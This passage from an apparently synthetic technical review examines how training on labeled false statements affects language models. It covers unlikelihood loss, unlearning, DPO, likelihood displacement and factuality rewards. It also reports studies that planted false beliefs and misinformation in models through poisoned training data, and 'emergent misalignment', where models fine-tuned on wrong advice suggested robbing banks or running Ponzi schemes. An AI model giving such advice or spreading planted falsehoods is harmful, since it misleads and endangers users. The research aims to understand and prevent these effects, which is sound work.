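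Models seem to need more text to learn false facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B was trained on generated documents about 40 false facts. Its belief rate was 8 percent with one document per fact, 28 percent with 100 and only 32 percent with 500. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that models usually need 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more for implausible facts.

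How much a model seems to have learned also depends on the test. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false capital. When asked directly, the models favored the false capital 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. A simple program then picked each country's capital from eight cities, using only a model's answers to questions such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on the true capitals.

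The reverse also happened. With half as many false statements, the smallest model still favored the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the program's pick changed from the true capital to the false one. A study of labels that uses only direct questions could miss this kind of damage.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real Facebook posts that falsely claimed police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken some kind of legal action against 183 people but had charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, corrected versions or neutral text, then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

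| Training text | Answers that asserted arson arrests |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Thirteen of the 15 assertions came in answer to prompts that did not mention arson. Repeated training runs on the false posts produced 2, 5 and 8 assertions out of 12, so the rate is uncertain, but no run on the other texts produced more than one. Models that no longer generated the figure of 183 still generated the claim that people had been arrested for arson, and training on posts with the correct figure of 24 but the misleading wording had the same effect. A label that marks only the figure as false would leave most of this story uncorrected.

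### Wrong advice that spreads into misconduct

In all of these experiments, the damage stayed close to the subject of the falsehoods. But fine-tuning a model to give wrong answers can have much wider effects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and math. They used GPT-4o to write a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each question, and fine-tuned copies of the model, each on one kind of answer. They then asked the copies 44 questions, mostly on other topics, and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. A copy trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi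 scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

Training on wrong answers had this effect in every field, while training on correct answers in the same fields did not. Subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones, so a developer cannot rely on catching only the obvious ones. In a mixture of correct and subtly wrong health advice, 25 percent wrong advice was enough to produce the effect.

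Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on wrong answers makes a model more likely to act like the people in its pretraining text who give bad advice, including villains and satirists. The model then takes on other behavior typical of those characters. To test this, they searched the model's internal activity for features that had become more active after fine-tuning. The most influential one responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misconduct, and weakening it in the fine-tuned copies reduced the misconduct. These results are evidence that the feature helps cause the misconduct, though other features had similar effects.

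The effect also occurs in models not made by OpenAI. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 7B gave more than 95 percent acceptable answers before training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, and more than 40 percent misaligned answers afterward. But the effect doesn't appear reliably. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six models on a mix of half ordinary chat and half bad medical, financial or sports advice, and only one showed significant misalignment, at 18 percent. The effect can also be reversed quickly. In a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misconduct.

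*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) started with a mixture of bad medical advice and harmless chat, and tested three changes to a selected quarter of the bad answers. Deleting them had little measurable effect on misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B, and rewording them showed no clear benefit, but replacing them with correct answers to the same questions cut misalignment by about a third. This doesn't show that filtering fails, because deletion still left three quarters of the bad answers in the data, and the OpenAI copies trained only on correct answers stayed well behaved. The experiment also didn't test labels, since each correct answer replaced a false one and the model never saw the two together.

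### Where a label has work to do

Without labels, models do best with errors that differ from one another, such as slips in arithmetic or misremembered dates, provided that the correct answer appears often enough to stand out. Labels also help least with these errors, as the birthday example showed.

Shared misconceptions are a better target for labels. They are consistent, so training does not weaken them, and when most documents on a subject repeat one, a model that matches its data will repeat it too. They also have enough in common that a label on one gives information about others. Some of that information may already be in the text, since falsehoods tend to cluster in certain kinds of documents. In Dolma, most of the support for disputed medical claims came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. Krestnikov's problems had no such cue, so his results may understate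 what a model can learn from ordinary web text without labels.

Wrong advice in the model's own voice does harm through what it implies about the character giving it. A label that changes this implication could help even if the model learns the false content. For example, an instruction that openly asks for wrong answers during training can suppress the misconduct in this way. Changing the implied speaker would not be enough for a planted story like the one about arson, because the model should not repeat the content itself.

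## Penalizing false statements during training

If developers know a statement is false, they can penalize it during training to make the model less likely to produce it. But the penalty only makes that falsehood less likely, and the rest of the training determines what the model writes instead.

### The unlikelihood loss

The best-known penalty is the unlikelihood loss, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*. Suppose a model gives "arthritis" a probability p after the words "cracking your knuckles causes". In ordinary training text, the word adds −log p to the loss. If a developer marks the word for a penalty, it instead adds

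−log(1 − p).

Here 1 − p is the probability that the model writes anything else. The penalty is 4.6 when p is 99 percent, 0.9 when it is 60 percent and 0.01 when it is 1 percent, so training lowers p. Developers usually combine the penalty with the ordinary loss for a word they do want:

L = −log p(wanted word) − α log(1 − p(unwanted word))

The weight α sets how much the penalty counts.

A model computes its probabilities from scores called logits, one for each token. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so the probabilities always add up to 1. The gradient of the loss determines how hard a training step pushes each logit, and in which direction. The penalty alone produces these pushes:

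- −α × p on the logit of the unwanted token
- +α × q × p / (1 − p) on the logit of any other token, where q is that token's own probability

The downward push shrinks with p, so the penalty weakens as the model becomes less likely to produce the falsehood. The upward push is proportional to q, so the tokens that were already probable gain the most, whether or not they are true.

### Where the probability goes

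Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question. The truth has a probability of 0.1, a labeled falsehood has 0.6, and another falsehood, which nobody has labeled, has 0.3. With α = 1, the factor p / (1 − p) is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and one training step pushes the logits as follows:

| | Truth | Labeled falsehood | Unlabeled falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty alone | +0.15 | −0.60 | +0.45 |
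| Ordinary loss on the true answer | +0.90 | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Both together | +1.05 | −1.20 | +0.15 |

Under the penalty alone, the unlabeled falsehood gains three times as much as the truth because it started out three times as probable. Adding the ordinary loss on the true answer, known as the likelihood term, makes the truth gain more than the unlabeled falsehood. The combined loss still raises the unlabeled falsehood slightly, but at α = 1 it raises the other wrong answers only while the labeled falsehood has more than half of the probability.

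If each logit moves by exactly the push it receives, the probabilities after four steps are:

| Training | Truth | Labeled falsehood | Unlabeled falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Penalty alone | 11% | 13% | 75% |
| True answer alone | 79% | 11% | 9% |
| Both together | 84% | 5% | 11% |

Most of the gain comes from training on the true answer. Adding the penalty raises the true answer's probability by another 5 points and roughly halves the labeled falsehood's remaining probability. The penalty alone leaves the true answer's probability about the same and makes the unlabeled falsehood the model's usual answer. These figures are only illustrative, because a real network takes much smaller steps and cannot move its logits independently. Still, they suggest that a fair test of a penalty needs a comparison model trained on the true answers alone.

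### From repetition to contradiction

Language models at the time often got stuck repeating a phrase. Welleck and colleagues designed the penalty to stop this, not to make models more truthful. They trained a transformer on about 100 million words of Wikipedia and penalized it for predicting words that had already appeared in the passage, unless the word actually came next. They then let the model write continuations and penalized the words in any phrase it repeated.

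When the model always wrote its most probable next word, the share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 44.2 to 5.8 percent, compared with 0.6 percent in human text. Fluency fell only slightly, with perplexity (roughly the number of words a model is choosing between) rising from 25.6 to 26.7. But a program can detect repetition from the text alone, which it cannot do for falsehoods.

In *Don't Say That!*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) extended the penalty to sentences that people had labeled, using pairs of conversational lines marked as agreeing, neutral or contradictory. They trained the model with the ordinary loss on lines that agreed with the earlier line or were neutral, and with the unlikelihood loss on every word of lines that contradicted it.

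Contradictions often share most of their words with the line they contradict, which makes them probable. After a speaker said "I do not like running though", the original model gave "I love running" a perplexity of 25.5 and "I despise running" 29.9, so it slightly favored the contradiction. After training, those perplexities were 226.9 and 9.4. When the speaker said they did like running, the trained model favored "I love running" instead, so it had learned to compare a line with what came before, not just to avoid certain sentences.

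Across the test set, the model chose a neutral line over a contradiction 78 percent of the time, up from 18 percent. Average perplexity rose from 12.5 to 248.9 for contradictions, but only from 11.4 to 11.9 for ordinary conversation. It rose more, from 17.5 to 26.6, for acceptable lines that agreed with the earlier line only indirectly. In full conversations, the model chose the neutral line 69.8 percent of the time, up from 36.8 percent.

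The original model had not trained on these pairs, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of extra training on acceptable lines. Li and colleagues also scored prewritten lines rather than counting contradictions in the model's own replies. Even a consistent speaker can be untruthful, for example by repeating an earlier false claim that knuckle cracking causes arthritis.

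### Negated facts in BERT

*Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues, 2021) applied the penalty to statements about the world. It used BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks. BERT often completes both "The capital of Cuba is" and "The capital of Cuba is not" with "Havana".

The researchers wrote a program that negates sentences from Wikipedia, and a reviewer found 94 of 100 negations correct. Each training item placed the original sentence before its negation and hid one word, as in "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___." The penalty lowered the probability the model gave to "soul". To preserve the model's existing knowledge, an additional training term, called distillation, kept its predictions close to the original BERT's on sentences the program had not negated.

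The test was negated LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank factual statements, each with "not" added. The error rate is how often the model's top guess is the word the negation rules out.

| Source of the facts | Original BERT | Distillation only | Penalty and distillation | Same, without the original sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 8.6% | 5.0% | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| ConceptNet | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
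| T-REx | 21.4% | 21.8% | 11.9% | 21.5% |
| Google-RE | 3.8% | 4.0% | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| Mean | 9.0% | 8.0% | 3.9% | 8.1% |

The penalty accounted for about four of the five points of improvement, and accuracy on the facts without "not" stayed within half a point. But the gain depended on showing the model the original sentence. Without it, the model had no information indicating that many of the negated sentences were false, and the penalty did no better than distillation alone.

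The method also did not work on a larger BERT, where the same settings failed to improve the error rate. Raising the learning rate tenfold reduced the error rate, but the share of true facts the model got right fell from 16.8 to 11.6 percent on SQuAD and from 19.3 to 13.6 percent on ConceptNet.

Negated LAMA is easy to pass because any word except the forbidden one counts as a success. For example, the trained model completed "Charles Nodier did not die in" with "vain". Handling "not" better is useful, but the test did not require the model to answer questions or judge unfamiliar claims. Four years later, *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) still listed unlikelihood training on plausible false statements as future work.

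### Penalizing a model's own mistakes

Recent research on penalties has focused on mathematics, where a program can check the answers. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely and the penalized ones less likely. Zhu, Xia and colleagues separated these two effects in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with only rewards for its correct answers or only penalties for its wrong ones.

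| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, with a standard method (PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% |

The penalty worked without a likelihood term, even though it too redistributes the freed probability in proportion to what each token already had. Two features of the setting help explain this. Before this training, the model could solve nearly every problem within 256 attempts, so the correct answer usually had some probability already. The program also kept checking the model's new answers, so if one wrong answer replaced another, the new one soon received a penalty too. Training on a fixed collection of labeled falsehoods doesn't include these repeated checks, and when a misconception is widespread, the true answer may have little probability to begin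 with.

Even here, performance declined after hundreds of steps of training on wrong answers alone. Including the correct answers at a tenth of the weight prevented the decline. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models.

### Penalizing only the words that are wrong

Most words in a false sentence are harmless. Penalizing all of "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" also penalizes "your" and "causes", which the model must still produce in true sentences. The problem is worst for tokens to which the model assigns a probability p near 1, such as punctuation, because the penalty, −log(1 − p), grows without limit as p approaches 1.

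Wrong answers can also contain correct steps. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that correct answers gained the least probability when the penalized answers were partly correct. *Pivot-SD* (2026) therefore applies the unlikelihood loss only to selected tokens of a failed answer, and caps their probability below 1 to keep the loss finite.

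*Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) automatically selects which tokens to penalize. The model writes an instruction that encourages bad reasoning, such as to act as a careless reasoner. A frozen copy then computes the probability of each token in the model's answer with and without that instruction. If the instruction raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the token gets a penalty with weight 0.3, and if the probability doesn't rise, the token gets no penalty. The method also replaces −log(1 − p) with 1 / (2 − p), which never exceeds 1, and adds a term that keeps the model close to its original predictions.

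Average scores on seven math benchmarks rose by 2.3 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 7.5 points for one with 4 billion and 6.0 points for one with 8 billion. Without the term that kept the model close to its original predictions, training collapsed partway through. These gains are evidence that a carefully aimed penalty can be stable, but they don't show that labeled falsehoods are useful, because the method uses no labels.

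### How much the choice of negative example matters

Pei and colleagues also tried replacing the bad instruction with irrelevant Wikipedia articles, which worked about as well. Welleck and colleagues had similarly found that penalizing a random tenth of the words their model generated cut repetition from 42.9 to 25.3 percent, although penalizing the actual repeats cut it further, to 13.0 percent.

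In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) directly compared types of wrong answer. They trained one copy of a model on correct answers to grade-school science questions and another on wrong answers, both with the ordinary next-token loss. To choose between options, they scored each one by its log-probability under the first copy minus its log-probability under the second, so options that looked typical of wrong answers scored lower.

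Mistral-7B scored 60.0 percent before training, 66.3 percent after training on the correct answers alone, and 81.2 percent with the wrong answers added. Most of the improvement came within a few hundred examples, too few to teach the model much science, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge. Plausible wrong answers helped most, but even using unrelated text from another benchmark as the wrong answers raised the score to about 70 percent.

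This is some of the best evidence that false statements can improve discernment. However, it is limited to multiple-choice questions, and the paired models can't easily write their own answers. The training and test questions also came from the same benchmark, so the second copy may have partly learned how test writers phrase wrong options. Unrelated text helped too, so a study that credits labeled falsehoods with a gain should compare them with negative examples that are not falsehoods.

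### Unlearning and damage to nearby knowledge

Researchers also use penalties to remove unwanted content from a trained model, which they call *unlearning*. A common method, *gradient ascent*, simply reverses the next-token loss. It differs from the other penalties in how hard it pushes down the logit of an unwanted token:

| Penalty | Push | At p = 0.99 | At p = 0.6 | At p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
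| Unlikelihood loss | −p | −0.99 | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| Reinforcement learning on wrong answers | −p(1 − p) | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.01 |
| Gradient ascent | −(1 − p) | −0.01 | −0.40 | −0.99 |

Gradient ascent changes the model most when the penalized token is already unlikely, so it never converges. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) links this to severe loss of general ability and to models that answer "I don't know" when they shouldn't. On TruthfulQA, such answers would count as truthful but not informative. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) proposes adding safe answers as targets, which serves the same purpose as the likelihood term.

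Unlearning a statement does the most damage to knowledge similar to it. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), making a model unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" impaired its recall of other true facts, because similar facts share much of their internal representation. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) likewise found the largest losses in retained items whose representations were closest to the forgotten ones. Penalizing a false claim about joints could therefore weaken a model's recall of true claims about joints. It could also weaken related falsehoods, but these experiments did not test that.

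*CURaTE* (2026) points out that a model can move away from one wrong answer by giving another. Its unlearning test on false TruthfulQA answers therefore measures how close the model's replies come to a refusal such as "I don't know".

Training a model on the truth is a more dependable way to correct a falsehood than waiting for it to fade during other training. Tian and Rizoiu took Qwen models that had learned false capitals for some countries and trained them further on text that left out those countries. The models then gave false capitals in 146 of 165 answers, up from 121. In their experiments, training on the matching true statements suppressed the false answers.

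## Training models to prefer true answers to false ones

Penalizing a falsehood makes it less probable but doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Preference training also gives the model a true answer to learn from, by pairing the falsehood with a true answer to the same prompt. The loss depends on how strongly the model favors one answer over the other. But the model can learn to favor the true answer over the false one without becoming more likely to give it, and the two answers may differ in ways other than truth.

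### Contrasting correct and corrupted summaries

Some of the first comparisons of this kind came from automatic summarization, where researchers can check a summary against its source article. In *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) trained models on news articles, each paired with correct and corrupted summaries. They made some corrupted summaries by swapping in a different name from the article or having another model fill in blanked-out names. They took others from the summarizer's own outputs, choosing those in which it had given a name or number a low probability.

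Their *contrastive loss* acts on the vectors (lists of numbers) with which the network represents each summary. For two correct summaries i and j of the same article, the loss is

−log [ e^sim(i, j) / Σₖ e^sim(i, k) ].

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which ranges from −1 to 1, and the sum covers every summary of the article except i, both correct and corrupted. If i has a similarity of 0.9 to the other correct summary and 0.8 to each of two corrupted ones, the loss is 1.03. If training reduces the similarity to the corrupted ones to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.69. Minimizing this loss trains the network to represent accurate and inaccurate summaries differently, which is closer to discernment than to truthfulness. Cao and Wang added the ordinary next-token loss on the correct summaries to teach the model what to write.

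Three judges then compared the resulting summaries with those from a model trained only on correct summaries. The table shows the share they rated more accurate than that model's and the share they rated less accurate, for 100 articles from each of two collections. The rest were ties.

| Training | XSum: more / less accurate | CNN/Daily Mail: more / less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast with the model's own doubtful summaries | 31.3% / 7.0% | 20.0% / 2.3% |
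| Contrast with summaries of other articles | 21.7% / 10.3% | 20.7% / 2.3% |
| Unlikelihood loss on corrupted summaries | 26.3% / 11.7% | 17.3% / 3.0% |

All three methods beat training on correct summaries alone. On XSum, summaries with realistic errors helped more than summaries of other articles, but on CNN/Daily Mail the two worked equally well, so the gain there did not depend on showing the model plausible falsehoods. Summarizing a supplied article is also a different task from answering a question about knuckles from memory.

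### Direct preference optimization

Most later work compares the probabilities of whole answers using *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers had previously trained a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score well. DPO replaces both steps with one loss on preference pairs:

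L = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)) ] )

- x is the prompt, y₊ is the better answer and y₋ is the worse one.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y after prompt x.
- π_ref(y|x) is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy from before this training.
- β is a positive number that sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference.
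- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
- log is the natural logarithm, and training averages L over all the pairs.

The formula follows from a standard model of preferences, in which each answer has a reward r and a rater prefers y₊ with probability σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋)). If a model maximizes reward but pays a cost for departing from the reference, its best policy is to multiply each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescale so that the total is 1. Solving for the reward gives

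r(y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + c(x),

where c(x) comes from the rescaling and is the same for every answer to the prompt. It cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, which leaves the expression inside σ.

The loss therefore depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If both answers became ten times less likely, it would not change. Suppose β = 0.1 and the probabilities move as follows:

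| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| False answer | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| All other answers | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.637 |

Before training, the model matches the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. After training, the first logarithm is log(0.08 / 0.10) = −0.223 and the second is log(0.05 / 0.20) = −1.386. The difference is 1.163, and multiplying it by β gives 0.116. Since σ(0.116) = 0.529, the loss is −log 0.529 = 0.637.

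The loss has improved even though the true answer is now less likely. Together, the two labeled answers have lost 0.17 of probability, which has moved to unlabeled answers. If those are mostly "I don't know", the model has become more truthful and less informative. If they are other misconceptions about knuckles, it may have become less truthful.

The loss also keeps raising the true answer's probability relative to the false one's long after the model has learned to rank them correctly. Its gradient is scaled by 1 − σ(…), which starts at 0.5. With β = 0.1, this weight halves only when the ratio of the true answer's probability to the false one's has grown by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

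### When the true answer becomes less likely

For one-token answers, DPO pushes the true token's logit up and the false token's logit down by the same amount, and does not push the others. The true answer would always become more likely if the logits could change independently, but it can become less likely because they share parameters.

A network computes each token's logit as the dot product of a vector for the text so far and a vector for the token. The simplest way to separate two tokens is to move the text vector in the direction of the true token's vector minus the false one's. Suppose the true token's vector is (3, 1), the false one's is (3, 0) and a third token's is (0, 2). The difference between the first two is (0, 1). Adding it to the text vector raises the true token's logit by 1, the false one's by 0 and the third token's by 2. If the three began at 10, 20 and 70 percent, they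 end at about 5, 4 and 92 percent. The third token gains most because subtracting the false token's vector from the true one's cancels the large component they share, and what remains points in the direction of the third token's vector.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this fall in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. The researchers demonstrated it by training models on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answers were single words. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

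| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |

The first case is harmless because the new answers mean the same as the old one. In the other two, the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings, and probability shifted to words with the opposite meaning. The same shift happened with longer answers. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of dangerous requests over others, its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the preferred answers lose probability on test prompts as well as training prompts.

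This creates a difficulty for training on labeled falsehoods, because the cleanest pairs for teaching truth may also be the most prone to displacement. The answers in these pairs differ only in whether they are true, such as "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" and the same sentence with "does not cause". Razin and colleagues could predict displacement from the similarity of the model's internal vectors for the two answers, but shared wording was a poor predictor, so some nearly identical sentences may not cause it.

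One remedy is to add the next-token loss on the true answer to the DPO loss. In the example with β = 0.1, the fall in the true answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.08 lowered the DPO loss by only 0.056 but would raise the added term by 0.223. If that term had a weight above about 0.25, the total loss would therefore rise. In the refusal experiment, removing the pairs with the most similar internal vectors worked better than adding this term.

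### Preferring the more accurate of a model's own answers

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used DPO to make models more factual without human labels. They had 7-billion-parameter Llama models write ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people. For each of 150 medical conditions, the models also answered six questions, six times each. GPT-3.5 split every text into single claims, and a smaller model checked each claim against Wikipedia. In each pair of texts written for the same prompt, the one with the larger share of supported claims was treated as preferred.

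The test used people and conditions held out from training. The starting model in this comparison had trained on all the sampled answers, good and bad.

| Llama-2-7B | Correct claims per answer | Incorrect claims per answer | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, before DPO | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% |
| Biographies, after DPO | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% |
| Medical answers, before DPO | 11.8 | 6.8 | 63.5% |
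| Medical answers, after DPO | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78.3% |

The tuned model made more correct claims, so its higher share of correct claims did not come only from saying less. The people it was tested on were not in the tuning data, so it must have learned something more general than a list of facts, such as which kinds of detail it tends to get wrong. GPT-4 also rated the tuned model's answers less conversational in about two thirds of a small sample.

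The source of the true answers mattered a great deal. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, trained Llama-2-7B on biographies with two kinds of pairs. In one, the model wrote both texts, and a fact-checker picked the better one. In the other, the model wrote the preferred text with access to retrieved documents, which made it more accurate, and wrote the rejected text from memory.

| Llama-2-7B, writing from memory | Share of claims correct | Incorrect claims per biography |
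|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 39.1% | 22.0 |
| DPO on its own better and worse texts | 41.6% | 20.7 |
| DPO on retrieval-based texts against its own | 23.5% | 34.9 |

The preferred texts were more accurate in the second kind of pair, yet training on those pairs left the model much less truthful. Lin, Gao and colleagues attribute this to facts the model did not know. A biography written with documents at hand contains dates and job titles that the model cannot recall, so training it to prefer such texts teaches it to supply such details whether or not it knows them. The labels were mostly right, but the texts in a pair also differed in how much specific detail they contained, and the model could lower the loss by learning that difference instead.

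Long answers also mix true and false claims. Suppose the preferred answer contains nine true claims and one false one, and the rejected answer contains five of each. Ordinary DPO raises the relative probability of the false claim in the preferred answer and lowers that of the five true claims in the rejected one. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by checking each sentence and training only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

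### Pairs that reward confidence and length

Most preference data records which answer people or models liked better overall, and raters often like confident, detailed answers. When Lin, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B on ordinary preferences for following instructions, incorrect claims per biography rose from 26.8 to 35.0, while correct claims rose only from 21.1 to 24.6. Training on factual preferences alone cut incorrect claims to 23.9 and correct ones to 19.8, but judges of general helpfulness preferred that model's answers to those of the model trained on ordinary preferences only 40.8 percent of the time. The researchers also trained a model on both kinds of pairs, after an earlier fine-tuning stage in which they replaced human-written answers to factual prompts with the model's own. It made 28.5 incorrect and 25.9 correct claims per biography, with no loss of helpfulness. It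 still made more incorrect claims than the 70B model did before any preference training, because it made more claims overall.

In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) tried to repair ordinary preference data by having GPT-4o-mini mark each answer as factual or not. If the preferred answer was false and the rejected one true, they swapped the two. They also generated extra false answers by inserting plausible errors into true ones, and changed the loss to require a much wider gap between the answers in a pair when one was true and the other false.

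They tested seven open models on held-out prompts, with GPT-4o-mini scoring each answer from 0 to 10. The hallucination rate here is the share of answers that scored below 5, so it is not comparable with the rate in AA-Omniscience. These are four of the seven:

| Model | Original | Ordinary DPO | DPO with repaired pairs and wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
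| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models, while the new method brought it below the original in all but Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and graded the results, so some of the gain may reflect its particular judgments. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which do not depend on that judge, Qwen2.5-14B's score for picking the one true option rose from 50.0 to 58.5 percent. However, such questions test whether a model can recognize true answers more than whether it gives them.

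### Rewarding accurate answers as the model writes them

Pairs collected in advance go out of date as the model changes. Reinforcement learning avoids this because a checker scores the model's new answers throughout training, so its latest falsehoods become the negative examples. Recent methods compare each answer's score with the average score for answers to the same prompt.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with DPO using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first had the model write ten answers to each of about 3,000 prompts and fine-tuned it on the most accurate answer to each. They then trained one copy of the fine-tuned model with DPO on about 3,700 pairs and another with reinforcement learning. The results are averages over six sets of open-ended questions. They used GPT-4o to judge how often each model's answer was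 more helpful than the original model's.

| Training | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Best answers only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Best answers, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Best answers, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO and reinforcement learning produced claims that were about equally accurate, but DPO's answers were much less helpful. The researchers had kept the lengths of the two answers in each DPO pair within about 10 percent of each other, so the pairs did not simply teach the model to write less.

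Experiments with different rewards suggest that training a model for accuracy can make its answers less relevant. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only the share of supported claims, accuracy reached 69.7 percent, but GPT-4o preferred the answers only 43.5 percent of the time. Adding a reward for making more supported claims raised accuracy to 74.5 percent but lowered the preference to 36.9 percent, because the model padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. In an early run, when asked who Leon Wildes is, a model said he is an immigration attorney and then recited facts about immigration law. The version in the table also earned a small reward when a second model judged its answer better than the original model's, which removed most of the padding.

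For short questions, the reward also has to distinguish a wrong answer from no answer. *TruthRL* (2025) gives −1 for a false answer and 0 for declining. Suppose a model tries a question it cannot answer four times, giving three false answers and one "I don't know". The average reward is −0.75, so training favors declining, which scores 0.75 above the average, over answering falsely, which scores 0.25 below it.

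### Mistakes in the labels

Nearly all of these labels come from automatic checkers, because human checking is slow and expensive. Tian and colleagues had human evaluators recheck answers from Llama-1-7B before and after DPO. On biographies, the automatic checker measured an improvement of 25 points and the human evaluators measured 26. On medical questions, the checker measured 27 points and the evaluators 18, so the checker overstated the improvement by about half.

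A checker's mistakes harm training more when they are not independent. Suppose a checker is right about 90 percent of single claims, and a pair consists of one true and one false claim. If its mistakes on the two are independent, it reverses the pair only when it gets both wrong, which happens 1 percent of the time. In another 18 percent of cases it rates the two equally, and the developer can discard the pair. But if the claims contradict each other, a checker that is wrong about one will also be wrong about the other, so it reverses 10 percent of such pairs. For example, a checker that marks the misconception that knuckle cracking causes arthritis as true will mark its denial as false. These reversals are also consistent, like the coherent errors in Krestnikov's experiments, so more data will not average them out.

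This is a particular risk when the model checks its own answers. Tian and colleagues also built preference pairs without any reference text by asking the base model the same question 20 times and using how often it gave its most common answer as a measure of truth. With these pairs, Llama-2's share of correct claims rose from 70.1 to 84.6 percent on biographies and from 63.5 to 70.4 percent on medical questions. The method suits facts on which a model's errors are scattered, because a model that has absorbed a common misconception may give the same wrong answer all 20 times. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which bases rewards on a model's existing knowledge, acknowledges that this could reinforce the model's mistakes. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) instead combines several fallible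 checkers to label pairs of summaries, which should help insofar as the checkers make different mistakes.

### What the false answers add

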